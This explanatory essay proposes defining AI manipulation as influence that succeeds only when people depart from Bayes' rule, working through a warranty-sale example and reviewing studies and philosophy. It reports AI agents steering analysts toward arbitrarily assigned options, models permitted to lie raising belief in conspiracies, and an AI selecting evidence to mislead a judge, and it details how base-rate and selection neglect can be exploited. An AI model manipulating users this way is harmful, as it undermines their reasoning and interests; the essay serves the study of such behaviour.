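# Defining AI manipulation as influence that works only when people fail to update as Bayesians

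## Bayes' rule, and why AI developers need a definition of manipulation

Manipulation is influence that is widely regarded as underhand. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can assess, and from coercion, which uses force or threats. Exactly how these differ is still unsettled, and the question now matters in practice to companies that build AI systems, because their chatbots talk with more than a billion people. One proposed definition uses Bayes' rule, a result in probability theory that specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. On this definition, an influence is manipulative when it succeeds only because the listener departs from the rule.

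OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026). In February, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gave a figure of 700 million in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on AI risks for policymakers. They judge that such contact influences people's opinions, purchases and actions, and that much of this influence is harmless or even useful. Some assistants now also act on a person's behalf. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents, called dots, start work without a prompt and can pay for purchases in the United States, though the user confirms every payment. The same system can therefore recommend a product and buy it for the user.

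A chatbot can reach many people and still have little effect on their views. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into openly persuasive conversations. The experiment covered only one policy, so it does not justify assuming that a chatbot would shift ten million people out of a billion.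 Developers need a definition of manipulation even if most effects turn out to be small, because they already have to sort acceptable influence from unacceptable.

### Influence, persuasion, coercion and deception

Influence, in the broad sense, is any change that one party causes in another's beliefs, wants or actions. Examples include a rain forecast that makes a walker take an umbrella, a maths lesson, and a doctor's advice to stop smoking. A developer that forbade its system all influence would prevent it from advising or teaching, which is most of what people want it for. Bengio and colleagues see a milder form of this problem in existing proposals, where measures that limit manipulation will probably also limit educational, emotional and commercial uses.

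To illustrate the narrower terms, suppose a seller wants a customer to buy a warranty with her washing machine. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasive AI, defines persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making in a way she can, in principle, resist. If the seller shows the customer the model's repair record and she buys the warranty after reading it, he has persuaded her rationally, because he gave her evidence she could assess. Coercion takes options away. If the seller keeps her bank card until she signs, he is coercing her, whatever she thinks of the warranty.

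Deception works by causing a false belief, as when the seller invents the repair record. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, require that the false belief be caused deliberately. Jones and Bergen omit that condition because researchers dispute whether language models have intentions, and they accept that their definition is broader than the everyday meaning. Both groups class deception as a form of manipulation.

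Lying is not the only form of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to give Tonya good reasons to do what he wants and is unwilling to threaten her. He might charm her, nag her, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will disapprove, or sulk until she gives in. People commonly call each of these tactics manipulative, and several involve no falsehood.

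If manipulation is any influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion, then a host who dims the lights so that his guests relax is manipulating them. Anyone who accepts this definition and also holds that manipulation is always wrong must condemn him, along with every other influence that is not rational persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects that combination as too radical for most people to accept. Manipulation is also hard to separate from rational persuasion. Jones and Bergen doubt that a bright line exists in cases such as the selective use of facts, where a seller shows a customer only the worst months of a true repair record.

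### Forbidding, testing and proving

A developer could write a rule against lies and threats without any theory of manipulation, but the rule would let through influence that involves neither. Obozrevatel's Russian-language news story *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran an experiment on this kind of influence. Fifty professional analysts each used an AI agent to help assess an advisory programme at a fictional farming cooperative. At four points the analysis had two defensible options, and a coin toss decided which one the agent favoured. The agents had instructions to argue convincingly, to leave the data undistorted and to give way if the evidence favoured the other option.

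The analysts chose their agent's option 86% of the time. Those who started with the opposite view switched in 60% of cases, while those who agreed with the agent from the start abandoned their view in only 6%. Anthropic had deliberately strengthened the agents' leanings, so everyday influence may well be weaker. But this influence did not require lying, and it is not obvious whether a rule should forbid it. Because a coin flip determined the agent's preference, that preference was not evidence for either option, but the agent's arguments may have been good ones.

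Testing runs into the same problem, because the size of a change in belief does not show how the change came about. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The researchers permitted the models to lie and told them either to promote the theory or to argue against it. The models raised belief substantially in the first group and lowered it in the second. The first group also rated the model as more informative than the second group did, so asking people whether they had learned something would not have shown how their beliefs changed either.

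Testers therefore have to choose which behaviours to count. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight cues, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency, and used a language model to find them in conversations about public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses from Google's Gemini 3 Pro when the researchers told it to use such cues, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. They also measured how often their 10,101 participants changed their minds or acted differently. They called this measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation, because ordinary persuasion may have produced some of the change.

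*CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for comparing models, has rules for 15 strategies instead. Two of them are faking authority and "doubling down", which means refusing to admit a fault after the user has pointed it out. Neither is among DeepMind's eight cues, so a chatbot that never concedes a mistake could do badly on *CogManip* and pass DeepMind's test. General guidance may leave the definition to the organisation. Under *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, organisations must define criteria to separate legitimate influence from unacceptable manipulation, and then monitor their systems against them.

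A proof that a system never manipulates would require still more, since it would have to cover every conversation the system could have, including those no tester thought of. A list of cues cannot support such a proof. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) conceded that the field had no widely agreed theory of manipulation and that its own broad definition might include too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised in March 2026, still reported no settled theory. Bayes' rule is appealing partly because it supplies a standard of good reasoning exact enough to calculate with.

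### The rule and the warranty

Suppose the customer in the shop knows from the failure rate of similar machines that hers has a 10% chance of failing. A failure would cost her 200. The warranty costs 80 and would cover the whole loss.

To choose by expected value, she multiplies each possible cost by its probability and takes the option with the lower total. The warranty costs 80 whatever happens. Going without it costs 200 times the probability of failure, which comes to 20 at a probability of 10%. The two options break even at 40%, since 0.4 × 200 = 80, so buying the warranty is better only above that probability. This assumes she cares only about the average cost. A shopper who dreads surprise bills could sensibly buy at a lower probability.

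Now she notices a warning sign, say a rattle during the spin cycle. The rattle appears in 80% of machines that will fail and in 20% of those that will not. Bayes' rule combines three quantities. Her *prior* is the belief she held before the evidence, here 10%. The *likelihoods* are the probabilities of the evidence under each hypothesis, here 80% if the machine will fail and 20% if it will not. The *posterior* is the belief she should hold afterwards:

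$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{rattle}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31$$

Out of 1,000 machines, 100 will fail, and 80 of those rattle. Of the 900 that will not fail, 180 also rattle. So 80 of the 260 rattling machines will fail, or about 31%. The rattle has tripled her estimate, but she should still decline the warranty, because going without it now costs about 62 on average.

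Silence is also evidence. Of the 740 machines that do not rattle, only 20 will fail, so hearing no rattle should lower her estimate to about 3%. If she weights the two posteriors by how often each comes up, they average exactly the 10% she began with. Before she listens, then, a shopper who follows the rule cannot expect listening to push her, on average, towards the warranty.

A second sign can change the decision. Suppose a leak is as strong a sign of failure as the rattle, and that the two signs are independent within each group, so that among machines that will fail, a rattle makes a leak neither more nor less likely, and the same holds among machines that will not. Both signs then appear in 64 of the 100 machines that will fail (80% of 80%) and in 36 of the 900 that will not (20% of 20%). Of the 100 machines with both signs, 64 will fail.

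| What she has observed | Chance of failure | Average cost without the warranty | Buy for 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 20 | No |
| No rattle | about 3% | about 5 | No |
| Rattle | about 31% | about 62 | No |
| Rattle and leak | 64% | 128 | Yes |

Independence matters here. If a single loose part always caused the rattle and the leak together, she would learn nothing new from the leak, and her estimate should stay at 31%. If she counted the leak as new evidence, she would raise her estimate to 64% and buy a warranty she should have refused.

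People often depart from the rule. Base-rate neglect is giving too little weight to the prior. The shopper does this if she hears that 80% of failing machines rattle, takes 80% as the chance that hers will fail, and buys the warranty. Over-reaction is updating more than the evidence justifies. She over-reacts if she treats the rattle as eight times as common in failing machines as in sound ones, when it is only four times as common, and so arrives at 47%. Under-reaction is updating too little. She under-reacts if she finds both signs, raises her estimate only to 30%, and goes without a warranty she needed.

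Researchers model these habits as distortions of Bayesian updating. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), one model of belief revision has a parameter, β. The model follows Bayes' rule when β equals 1, under-reacts to evidence when β is below 1, and over-reaches when it is above 1. *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) models a listener who has an imperfect grasp of both the prior and the likelihoods, and who reasons only a few steps deep about the speaker's intentions. As those limits loosen, the model approaches a standard model of an ideal listener.

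## The definition by comparison with an ideal Bayesian

A seller can profit from a shopper's base-rate neglect. Under the Bayesian definition, whether he has manipulated her depends on a comparison with an imagined shopper, her *Bayesian counterpart*. The counterpart has the same prior, preferences and evidence, but she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and then picks the option with the best expected result. The seller has manipulated the real shopper if his message gets her to do what he wants and would not have got the counterpart to do it.

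In symbols, let θ stand for the unknown facts (the machine will fail or it will not), p(θ) for the listener's prior, u(a, θ) for how good action a is for her if θ is true, and m for the speaker's message. After the message, the counterpart takes the action

$$a_B(m) = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta p(\theta \mid m)\,u(a,\theta)$$

which is the action with the highest average value once she has weighted each possibility by its Bayesian posterior. The real listener holds some posterior of her own, q(θ | m), and takes the action a_R(m). If g is the speaker's goal, the message is manipulative when the listener would not have done g without it, a_R(m) = g, and a_B(m) ≠ g.

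The machine in the shop rattles. The customer knows that 1 in 10 machines fail and that 1 in 5 of the rest rattle, but not how often failing machines do. The seller truthfully tells her that 8 in 10 machines that failed had rattled beforehand. She takes this to mean an 80% risk of failure, calculates an average loss of 160 without the warranty, and buys it for 80. Her ideal Bayesian counterpart puts the same figure into Bayes' rule, gets a 31% risk, and declines the warranty. The definition therefore counts the seller's true statement as manipulation.

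This verdict depends on what the customer believed beforehand, including things the seller never mentioned. Had she thought that only 2% of sound machines rattle, her counterpart would have reached 82% and bought the warranty too, and the sale would not have counted as manipulation. That is reasonable if she misremembered the figure, but much less so if the seller had spent the previous month telling her that sound machines hardly ever rattle, because her counterpart would then inherit a belief that he gave her. So the comparison has to start from the prior the listener held before the speaker's first message. For a chatbot that has talked with someone every day for a year, nobody is likely to have a record of that prior.

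The ideal Bayesian counterpart is also an awkward standard. She already knows every logical consequence of her beliefs (*logical omniscience*), so an honest argument that only draws out such a consequence cannot change her mind. It may well persuade a real listener, and the definition would then count it as manipulation. She will also believe a lie if the liar has a good enough reputation, so a developer who adopts the definition still needs a separate rule against lying.

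No full published defence of the definition has turned up, but several papers come close to it. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes manipulation as shaping people's beliefs, emotions or decisions by exploiting vulnerabilities in how they make judgments, and base-rate neglect is surely one of those. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) borrows an older distinction between influence that bypasses reason and influence that counters it, and adds that both can exploit people's reliance on rules of thumb. Akbulut and colleagues' account is closer still in form, since they write that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's rational scrutiny. They give no rule for what that scrutiny should conclude, but Bayes' rule would supply one.

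*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, considers comparing a person with an idealised copy who has unlimited time and good conditions in which to reflect. An AI would be manipulating the person if it pushed her away from the copy's conclusions, and counselling her if it pushed her towards them. The copy may come to want different things through reflection, whereas the Bayesian counterpart keeps the person's wants and only handles the evidence better. The author thinks the idea is worth considering but has no idea what training would give an AI such an abstract motivation.

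### Three versions of the test

An *outcome test* compares what the two shoppers do. It gives a yes-or-no answer, which a rule needs, but a trivial difference can flip that answer. The warranty is worth buying at probabilities above 40%. If the customer's estimate jumps to 80%, the seller has manipulated her if her Bayesian counterpart's estimate stops at 39%, but not if it reaches 41%.

A *measure of degree* has no sharp cutoff, because it is the distance between the listener's actual posterior and the Bayesian one. A *selection test* instead depends on whether the speaker chose the message because the listener would depart from Bayes' rule.

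These tests can disagree about a single sale. Suppose the machine rattles and leaks, so that the correct estimate of its chance of failing is 64%. The seller could tell the customer that. Instead he tells her that 8 in 10 failed machines had rattled and 8 in 10 had leaked, because he has noticed that customers who hear it this way forget how rare failures are. She forgets too, starts from a fifty-fifty chance of failure before considering the signs, arrives at 94%, and buys. Her ideal Bayesian counterpart also buys, so the outcome test finds no manipulation. But her belief is 30 points too high, and the seller fails the selection test.

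The verdicts reverse if a trainee reads the original sentence about the rattle off a card, with no idea that it misleads people. (Whoever wrote the card may have known better.)

| Sale | Customer's estimate | Counterpart's estimate | Outcome test | Degree | Selection test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rattle and leak, seller picks the confusing wording | 94% | 64% | No manipulation | 30 points | Manipulation |
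| Rattle only, trainee reads from a card | 80% | 31% | Manipulation | 49 points | No manipulation |

The degree depends on the unit of measurement. In percentage points, the trainee's customer is further off. In odds, the two customers are equally wrong, each nine times too high, because both ignored that sound machines outnumber failing ones by nine to one. In money, the trainee's customer loses about 18 on average by buying, and the other customer loses nothing. Odds are probably the best measure of the error, and money the best measure of the harm.

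Researchers already make similar comparisons for other purposes. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, language models played the listener, and the researchers compared the models' reported beliefs with Bayesian posteriors calculated as if the pieces of evidence were independent. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with these posteriors, but every model deviated from Bayes' rule even when prompted to follow it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares a conversation with a real person to one with a simulated listener that starts from the same opinions on the same proposition. The simulated listener is a network of beliefs linked by probabilities. It is close to a working Bayesian counterpart, but it is meant to imitate people, and a counterpart has to reason better than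 they do.

The selection test also labels some speakers manipulative when it probably should not. In de Clippel and Zhang's *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), a doctor has his patient's interests at heart and knows that she reacts too little to bad news, so he must work out which medical tests will persuade her to have surgery when she needs it. Like the seller, he chooses his evidence because his listener departs from Bayes' rule. But she reaches the conclusion her Bayesian counterpart would have reached, and he would stop trying to persuade her if surgery were unnecessary. The seller would have used the confusing wording at 31% as well. To avoid labeling the doctor manipulative, a selection test therefore has to consider what the speaker would have done had the facts been different.

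### What "only because" requires

By the definition, manipulative influence succeeds *only because* the listener departs from Bayes' rule. "Only because" has to mean that the influence would have failed without the departure, however much honest evidence contributed. The customer who treats the rattle as twice as strong a sign as it is goes from 10% to 47% and buys. The genuine evidence accounts for the rise to 31%, and her error accounts for the rest. Her error without the rattle would have taken her only to 18%, so the definition can't require the departure to explain the whole change.

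The case of the rattle and leak is harder, since the customer would have bought the warranty on this evidence without the error, and with the error she would have bought it on much weaker evidence. On the reading just given, the seller did not manipulate her, because a customer who made no mistake would also have bought. Yet this customer did reason from the mistake, as a change in the facts shows. If only one machine in a hundred failed, her Bayesian counterpart would put the risk at 14% and decline, while she would ignore the failure rate, say 94% again, and buy.

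One response is to accept that a lucky error excuses the speaker. This keeps the outcome test simple, and it may be good enough for a company deciding whether to refund a customer. It looks too lenient for judging how a system behaves in general, and a tester would do better to vary the failure rate and see whether listeners' choices change with it. Looking at the conclusion alone is not enough. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes two analysts who read the same reports of election irregularities. One objectively updates a strong prior and the other seeks out evidence that favours the outcome she wants, yet they may reach exactly the same view.

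Alan Strudler proposed a condition of the same form, but based on ignorance instead of error. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, it is sufficient for manipulation that a chain of events has its effect "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Unlike Strudler's condition, the Bayesian one covers a customer who knows that the seller's figures are a trick but still gets the arithmetic wrong.

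### Literal and strategic counterparts

So far the counterpart has been a *literal* Bayesian, who takes the seller's words at face value. A *strategic* Bayesian also treats the choice of message as evidence, since the speaker could have sent a different one or kept quiet.

Whether the seller counts as manipulating the customer can depend on whether she is compared with a literal or a strategic counterpart. Suppose he ran three independent checks, each as informative as the rattle, and told her about the two that came up bad. She puts the risk at 64% and buys. A literal counterpart does the same, so there is no manipulation. A strategic counterpart knows that he ran three checks and that he mentions every bad result, so she infers that the third came up clean. This cuts her odds to a quarter of what they were, so she puts the risk at 31% and declines. By this comparison, the seller has manipulated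 the customer.

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) treats taking evidence at face value as a human irrationality called *selection neglect*. In its model, a person judges claims made by a superintelligent AI that can always find some evidence for whatever claim it is backing. Each piece of evidence multiplies the judge's odds on a false claim by about 2.7, and the judge does not account for how the AI found it. A judge who starts at 10% would reach 69% after three pieces of evidence. A literal Bayesian counterpart, who also takes the evidence at face value, would reach 69% too, so a definition that used this counterpart as its standard would not count the AI's influence as manipulation. This is a strong reason to use a strategic counterpart, who accounts for how the AI selects evidence.

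But how strategically should the ideal listener reason? *Strategies of Persuasion, Manipulation and Propaganda* (Franke and van Rooij, 2015) describes a hierarchy of reasoning levels used in game theory. A level-0 hearer is credulous and takes messages literally, a level-1 speaker takes advantage of her, a level-2 hearer sees through that speaker, and so on. Even at the top level, a speaker may still deceive a listener if she is unsure that he reasons as far as she does.

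Milgrom and Roberts showed that when speakers can omit things but cannot lie, the listener does best to assume the worst about whatever the speaker left out. The speaker then gains nothing by leaving anything out. If the definition compares real customers with this ideal listener, nearly every selective sales pitch that works would count as manipulation, because few real customers are that suspicious.

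"The same evidence" is also ambiguous once the counterpart considers the speaker's motives. Franke and van Rooij point out that a listener who has never considered that a speaker might want to mislead her will fully believe his message. If the customer does not know about the third check, a counterpart with only her information cannot allow for it, and the verdict is the same as when the counterpart takes the message literally. The people in Kalla's experiment who talked for weeks with a quietly persuasive chatbot were in a similar position. To catch such cases, the counterpart must know something about the speaker that the listener does not, and whoever applies the definition has to decide how much.

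### What speaks for the definition

Many accounts of manipulation require facts about the speaker's mind, which are hard to get for an AI system. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review four things a definition might refer to: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Under one proposal for intent, a system intended an action if it had alternatives and none of them was better according to its own utility function and world model. A language model's world model is usually implicit, so a tester cannot read it off directly. Covertness is not much easier to assess, because users can be mistaken about how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

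The outcome test and the measure of degree avoid these problems because they don't depend on what the system was trying to do. They do require the listener's prior, her wants and her response, which are hard to observe. *Alignment of Language Agents* had already left intent out of its definition, which instead required that the influence bypass rational deliberation. Carroll and colleagues consider that condition hard to assess in practice, whereas a Bayesian posterior can at least be calculated.

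The selection test depends on why the speaker chose a sentence, but a tester may be able to apply it without inspecting the system's internals. Carroll and colleagues mention a definition of agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A tester could use the same idea here by giving the model a simulated user who handles base rates correctly and checking whether it still uses the "8 in 10" sentence. If it switches to something else, the first user's error was probably why it chose the sentence.

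A definition that comes in degrees also lets a developer compare two versions of a chatbot by how far each leaves its users' beliefs from the Bayesian posterior, even if neither causes a bad purchase during testing. Under a yes-or-no definition, the two versions would look identical.

Another argument is that departures from Bayes' rule expose people to real losses. Franke and van Rooij claim that successful manipulation requires exploiting critical weaknesses, such as limited strategic reasoning, limited awareness, cognitive biases or susceptibility to social pressure. They use "manipulation" unusually broadly, to mean any purposeful influence on others, including influence that benefits the target. Their claim is most interesting for influence against the target's interests, which they call the main challenge.

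The argument for this definition starts from a conflict of interest. A seller wants a customer to buy a warranty whether or not her machine is faulty, but she wants it only if the machine is faulty. He tells her it is faulty. Since he would say so in either case, an ideally rational customer who knows his motives learns nothing from this, and a rational seller would not bother to try. Real sellers do try, and they often succeed. Franke and van Rooij conclude that the standard theory is wrong about listeners, and they study what happens when listeners are unaware of the speaker's motives, reason only a few steps ahead, or respond to how he frames a choice.

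This supports the Bayesian definition only in part. It is a claim about when manipulation succeeds, and a person could accept it while defining manipulation differently. Not every weakness on the list is a failure of updating. A customer who doesn't know that the seller earns a commission may be updating correctly on what she knows. Some economists even use "manipulation" for influence on listeners who make no mistakes. In *Memory Manipulation* (2026), the target is fully Bayesian, and the manipulation changes the spread of her beliefs but not their average.

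### Which errors a speaker can use

De Clippel and Zhang show that people who depart further from Bayesian updating are not necessarily easier to exploit. They start with *Bayesian persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow's model in which a speaker decides what evidence a perfect reasoner will see, and replace the perfect reasoner with a listener who makes mistakes. For many common mistakes, the listener's final belief depends only on her prior and the correct posterior. De Clippel and Zhang call the rule that turns the correct posterior into her actual one a *distortion function*.

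A widely used model of such mistakes is due to the economist David Grether. It gives the prior a weight α and the evidence a weight β:

$$\text{posterior odds} = (\text{prior odds})^{\alpha} \times (\text{likelihood ratio})^{\beta}$$

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the evidence is if the machine will fail than if it will not, which is 4 for the rattle. With both weights at 1 this is Bayes' rule. With α at 0 and β at 1 the listener ignores the base rate completely, and with a true failure rate of 10% her distortion function gives these values:

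| What she has learned | Correct estimate | Her estimate | Does she buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rattle | 3% | 20% | No |
| Something irrelevant | 10% | 50% | Yes, wrongly |
| Rattle | 31% | 80% | Yes, wrongly |
| Rattle and leak | 64% | 94% | Yes, rightly |

A seller can treat the buyer as a Bayesian who buys whenever the risk is above 7%, although the sensible threshold is 40%. This substitution lets de Clippel and Zhang reuse Kamenica and Gentzkow's method for finding the speaker's best strategy. It also shows that a message with no information is enough to make her buy. For example, the seller could tell her that 8 in 10 failing machines have white doors, when 8 in 10 sound machines do too.

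Some mistakes have no distortion function. One is counting a rattle and a leak from the same loose part as separate evidence, which economists call correlation neglect. The correct estimate is 31% whether the customer notices one sign or both, but her estimate is 31% if she notices one and 64% if she notices both, so no fixed rule turns the correct estimate into hers.

De Clippel and Zhang's extreme cases show that departing from Bayes' rule does not always make a listener more vulnerable to influence. The speaker does best with a gullible listener, who adopts any belief he suggests, and worst with a stubborn one, who never updates, though both depart from Bayes' rule. De Clippel and Zhang also prove that no two updating rules can be ranked across all possible payoffs if their distortion functions are invertible, meaning that the correct belief can always be recovered from the distorted one.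 Bayes' rule is therefore neither always better nor always worse for the speaker than any other rule of this kind. In one of their applications, a customer whose updating is biased against a product may do better on average because of the bias. A measure of the degree of manipulation therefore has to record the direction of the error as well as its size. Otherwise, a stubborn customer would count as manipulated even though the seller gained nothing from her.

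Direction also matters in von Beringe and Whitmeyer's *The Perils of Overreaction* (2024). The classic argument for Bayes' rule is that a bookie can offer anyone who breaks it a *Dutch book*, a series of bets that guarantees the bookie a profit. That bookie bets before and after the evidence arrives, sees the evidence himself, and knows what mistake the other person makes. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer consider a weaker exploiter. He knows how the target updates but does not see her evidence, and he makes a single offer after she has seen it, which she can refuse. They count her as exploitable if, for any sum, he can design an offer that costs her that much on average.

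A person who over-reacts to even one piece of evidence is exploitable in this sense. Nobody who updates correctly would buy the warranty, whether or not she hears a rattle. A customer who over-reacts to the rattle and reaches 47% does buy it, and loses about 18 on average. Since 26 machines in 100 rattle, customers who over-react this way lose about 5 each on average, counting those who hear nothing and decline. If the seller multiplies the price and the cover by a thousand, the loss grows a thousandfold.

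A person who always under-reacts, by contrast, is not exploitable. Take a customer who thinks the risk is 18% after a rattle and 5% after silence. An exploiter offers her a bet that pays 25 if the machine survives and costs her 75 if it fails. The bet is worth taking when the risk is below 25%. After a rattle she accepts when she should not, and loses about 6 on average. But she also accepts after silence, when the bet is very good, and gains about 22 on average. Silence is much more common than a rattle, so she gains 15 on average overall. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that the same holds for every offer, because an under-reactor's mistakes always pull her back towards her prior, and if she wrongly accepts a bet in one situation, she gains more from it in others.

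They see this as a possible justification for people's well-documented tendency to under-react in experiments that spell out the prior and the strength of the evidence. But surveys find that forecasters, households and investors over-react to news, so the protection may be missing where the stakes are higher.

People who under-react to evidence are still vulnerable to speakers who want them to do nothing. A manufacturer that has to disclose a fault, but would prefer that nobody asked for a repair, can count on such customers to discount the notice. Because the notice doesn't change what they do, the Bayesian definition doesn't cover this case. It could easily be extended by dropping the requirement that the message changed the listener's behavior, while keeping the requirement that she does what the speaker wants when her Bayesian counterpart would not.

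The protection also depends on the exploiter not knowing what she has seen. If he can hear the rattle too, he can offer the under-reactor that bet only when the machine rattles, and she will lose an average of about 6 per bet. A chatbot that has just read the inspection report with her is in the same position, and unlike von Beringe and Whitmeyer's exploiter, it can also choose how to describe the report.

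## The view that manipulation bypasses or subverts reason

Under the Bayesian definition, a seller manipulates a customer when the customer ends up with a belief or choice that a better reasoner would not have reached. The main rival view concerns how the customer reached it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". On this view, a seller could manipulate a customer into a correct belief.

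### From Raz to hidden influence

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines an influence as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. He leaves "sufficiently" vague on purpose, because unreflective processes affect nearly every choice. A warning about deer crossing the road is clearly acceptable, subliminal advertising is clearly unacceptable, and a vivid presentation of a mortgage's advantages is borderline. He opens with a scene from the television series *Mad Men*, in which an advertising man sells Kodak a campaign for its slide projector by showing old family photographs and talking about the longing for home. Sunstein thinks the pitch is mildly manipulative because it works through association, although it does not rely on a lie. He suggests that a common sign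 of manipulation is that people justifiably feel betrayed afterwards.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) hold in *Online Manipulation* that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, which subverts another person's power to decide. An influence is hidden if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily become so. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, also by them, adds to the definition of online manipulation that the influence targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Secrecy impedes reasoning because people can only scrutinise an influence they know about.

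It is less clear what has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that it could be the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, or the way someone produced the message. If it is how the message was produced, any unlabelled chatbot text is manipulative, including a correct train time. If it is the mechanism, the seller who says that 8 in 10 failed machines had rattled exerts a hidden influence, because the customer hears every word but does not know that this wording makes people forget how rare failures are.

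### Bypassing and subverting

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) distinguishes bypassing reason from subverting it in order to argue against both accounts of manipulation. According to Gorin, the dominant view among philosophers is that a manipulator intentionally bypasses or subverts the other person's rational capacities. Those capacities let her revise her beliefs logically, weigh options against her values and preferences, adjust all of these when she learns something new, and act on her judgment about what she has most reason to do.

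A manipulator bypasses these capacities if his influence does not engage them at all. The standard philosophical examples are exotic. In one by Harry Frankfurt, a man called Black can control Jones's brain and so determine what Jones chooses. In one by Alfred Mele, a dean hires psychologists to brainwash an academic into working harder. Subliminal advertising would also bypass these capacities if it worked as people imagine, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its reputation is almost certainly wildly exaggerated.

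Read literally, a definition based on bypassing reason leaves out most of what people call manipulation, because hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses reason completely. Gorin's example is Jones, a presidential candidate and religious sceptic who quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives. Jones relies on them to infer that he shares their values and that they therefore have a reason to vote for him, so he can't be bypassing their reasoning. None of Irving's tactics for changing Tonya's mind, such as guilt trips and sulking, completely bypasses her deliberation either.

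Subverting reason means engaging it and corrupting it. Sometimes the influencer creates the disturbance. In another of Gorin's cases, officials use a compliant media to frighten the public before they push through a security bill that will enrich their patrons. The frightened citizens give too much weight to safety and fail to examine the bill. In other cases the influencer only exploits an existing flaw. A ninety-year-old patient demands a treatment that her doctor considers futile. He tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, instead of the equally true fact that 90% do, and she turns it down. She puts great weight on any chance of better health, so refusing because of the wording makes no sense by her own standards.

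To cover the doctor's case, Gorin tries out a definition based on the purpose of reason. An influence subverts a person's rational capacities if it works through a process that stops those capacities from serving the person's ends. The seller who relies on a customer's base-rate neglect does this, and the Bayesian definition also counts his influence as manipulation.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* reports that the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby divides manipulation differently. *Reason-bypassing* influence operates outside a person's awareness and rational evaluation. *Reason-countering* influence triggers emotions or desires that she is aware of, even if they contradict her reasoned judgment. Suppose the customer correctly puts the risk at 31% and knows the warranty is a poor deal, but the seller keeps describing flooded kitchens until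 she buys it to relieve her fear. She knows she is frightened, and her estimate of the risk stays at 31%.

The Bayesian tests give different results for this sale. The distance between the customer's belief and the correct one is zero, so the measured degree of manipulation is also zero. The sale still counts as manipulation under the outcome test, because the customer's Bayesian counterpart also picks the best option and would decline. But this holds only if the counterpart keeps the preferences the customer had when she walked in. If the dread the seller stirred up counts as one of her preferences, paying 80 to get rid of it may be sensible.

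### Why the treatment might matter more than the belief

Defenders of the bypassing view usually have moral reasons for caring how a person is influenced. Sunstein objects that a manipulator violates people's autonomy by using them as tools for his own purposes, and insults their dignity by showing them too little respect. The philosopher Claudia Mills says that a manipulator uses reasons as "causal levers", picking whichever will move the person, whether or not it is any good. Kantians make the same complaint when they say we have a duty to reason with other people rather than operate them like machines. If this is right, a seller who treats a customer as a mechanism has wronged her even if the belief he gives her is true.

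Manipulation that helps its target is a good test of this argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. Irving probably did the right thing overall, but it would have been better to find another way. If manipulation were wrong only when it did harm, there would be nothing to regret. Massimo Renzo, a philosopher who defends a Kantian account, explains the regret by saying that Irving imposes an end on Tonya, even though that end is her own happiness. The Bayesian definition cannot explain it this way. If Tonya's Bayesian counterpart would also have stayed away, the definition implies that Irving did not manipulate her.

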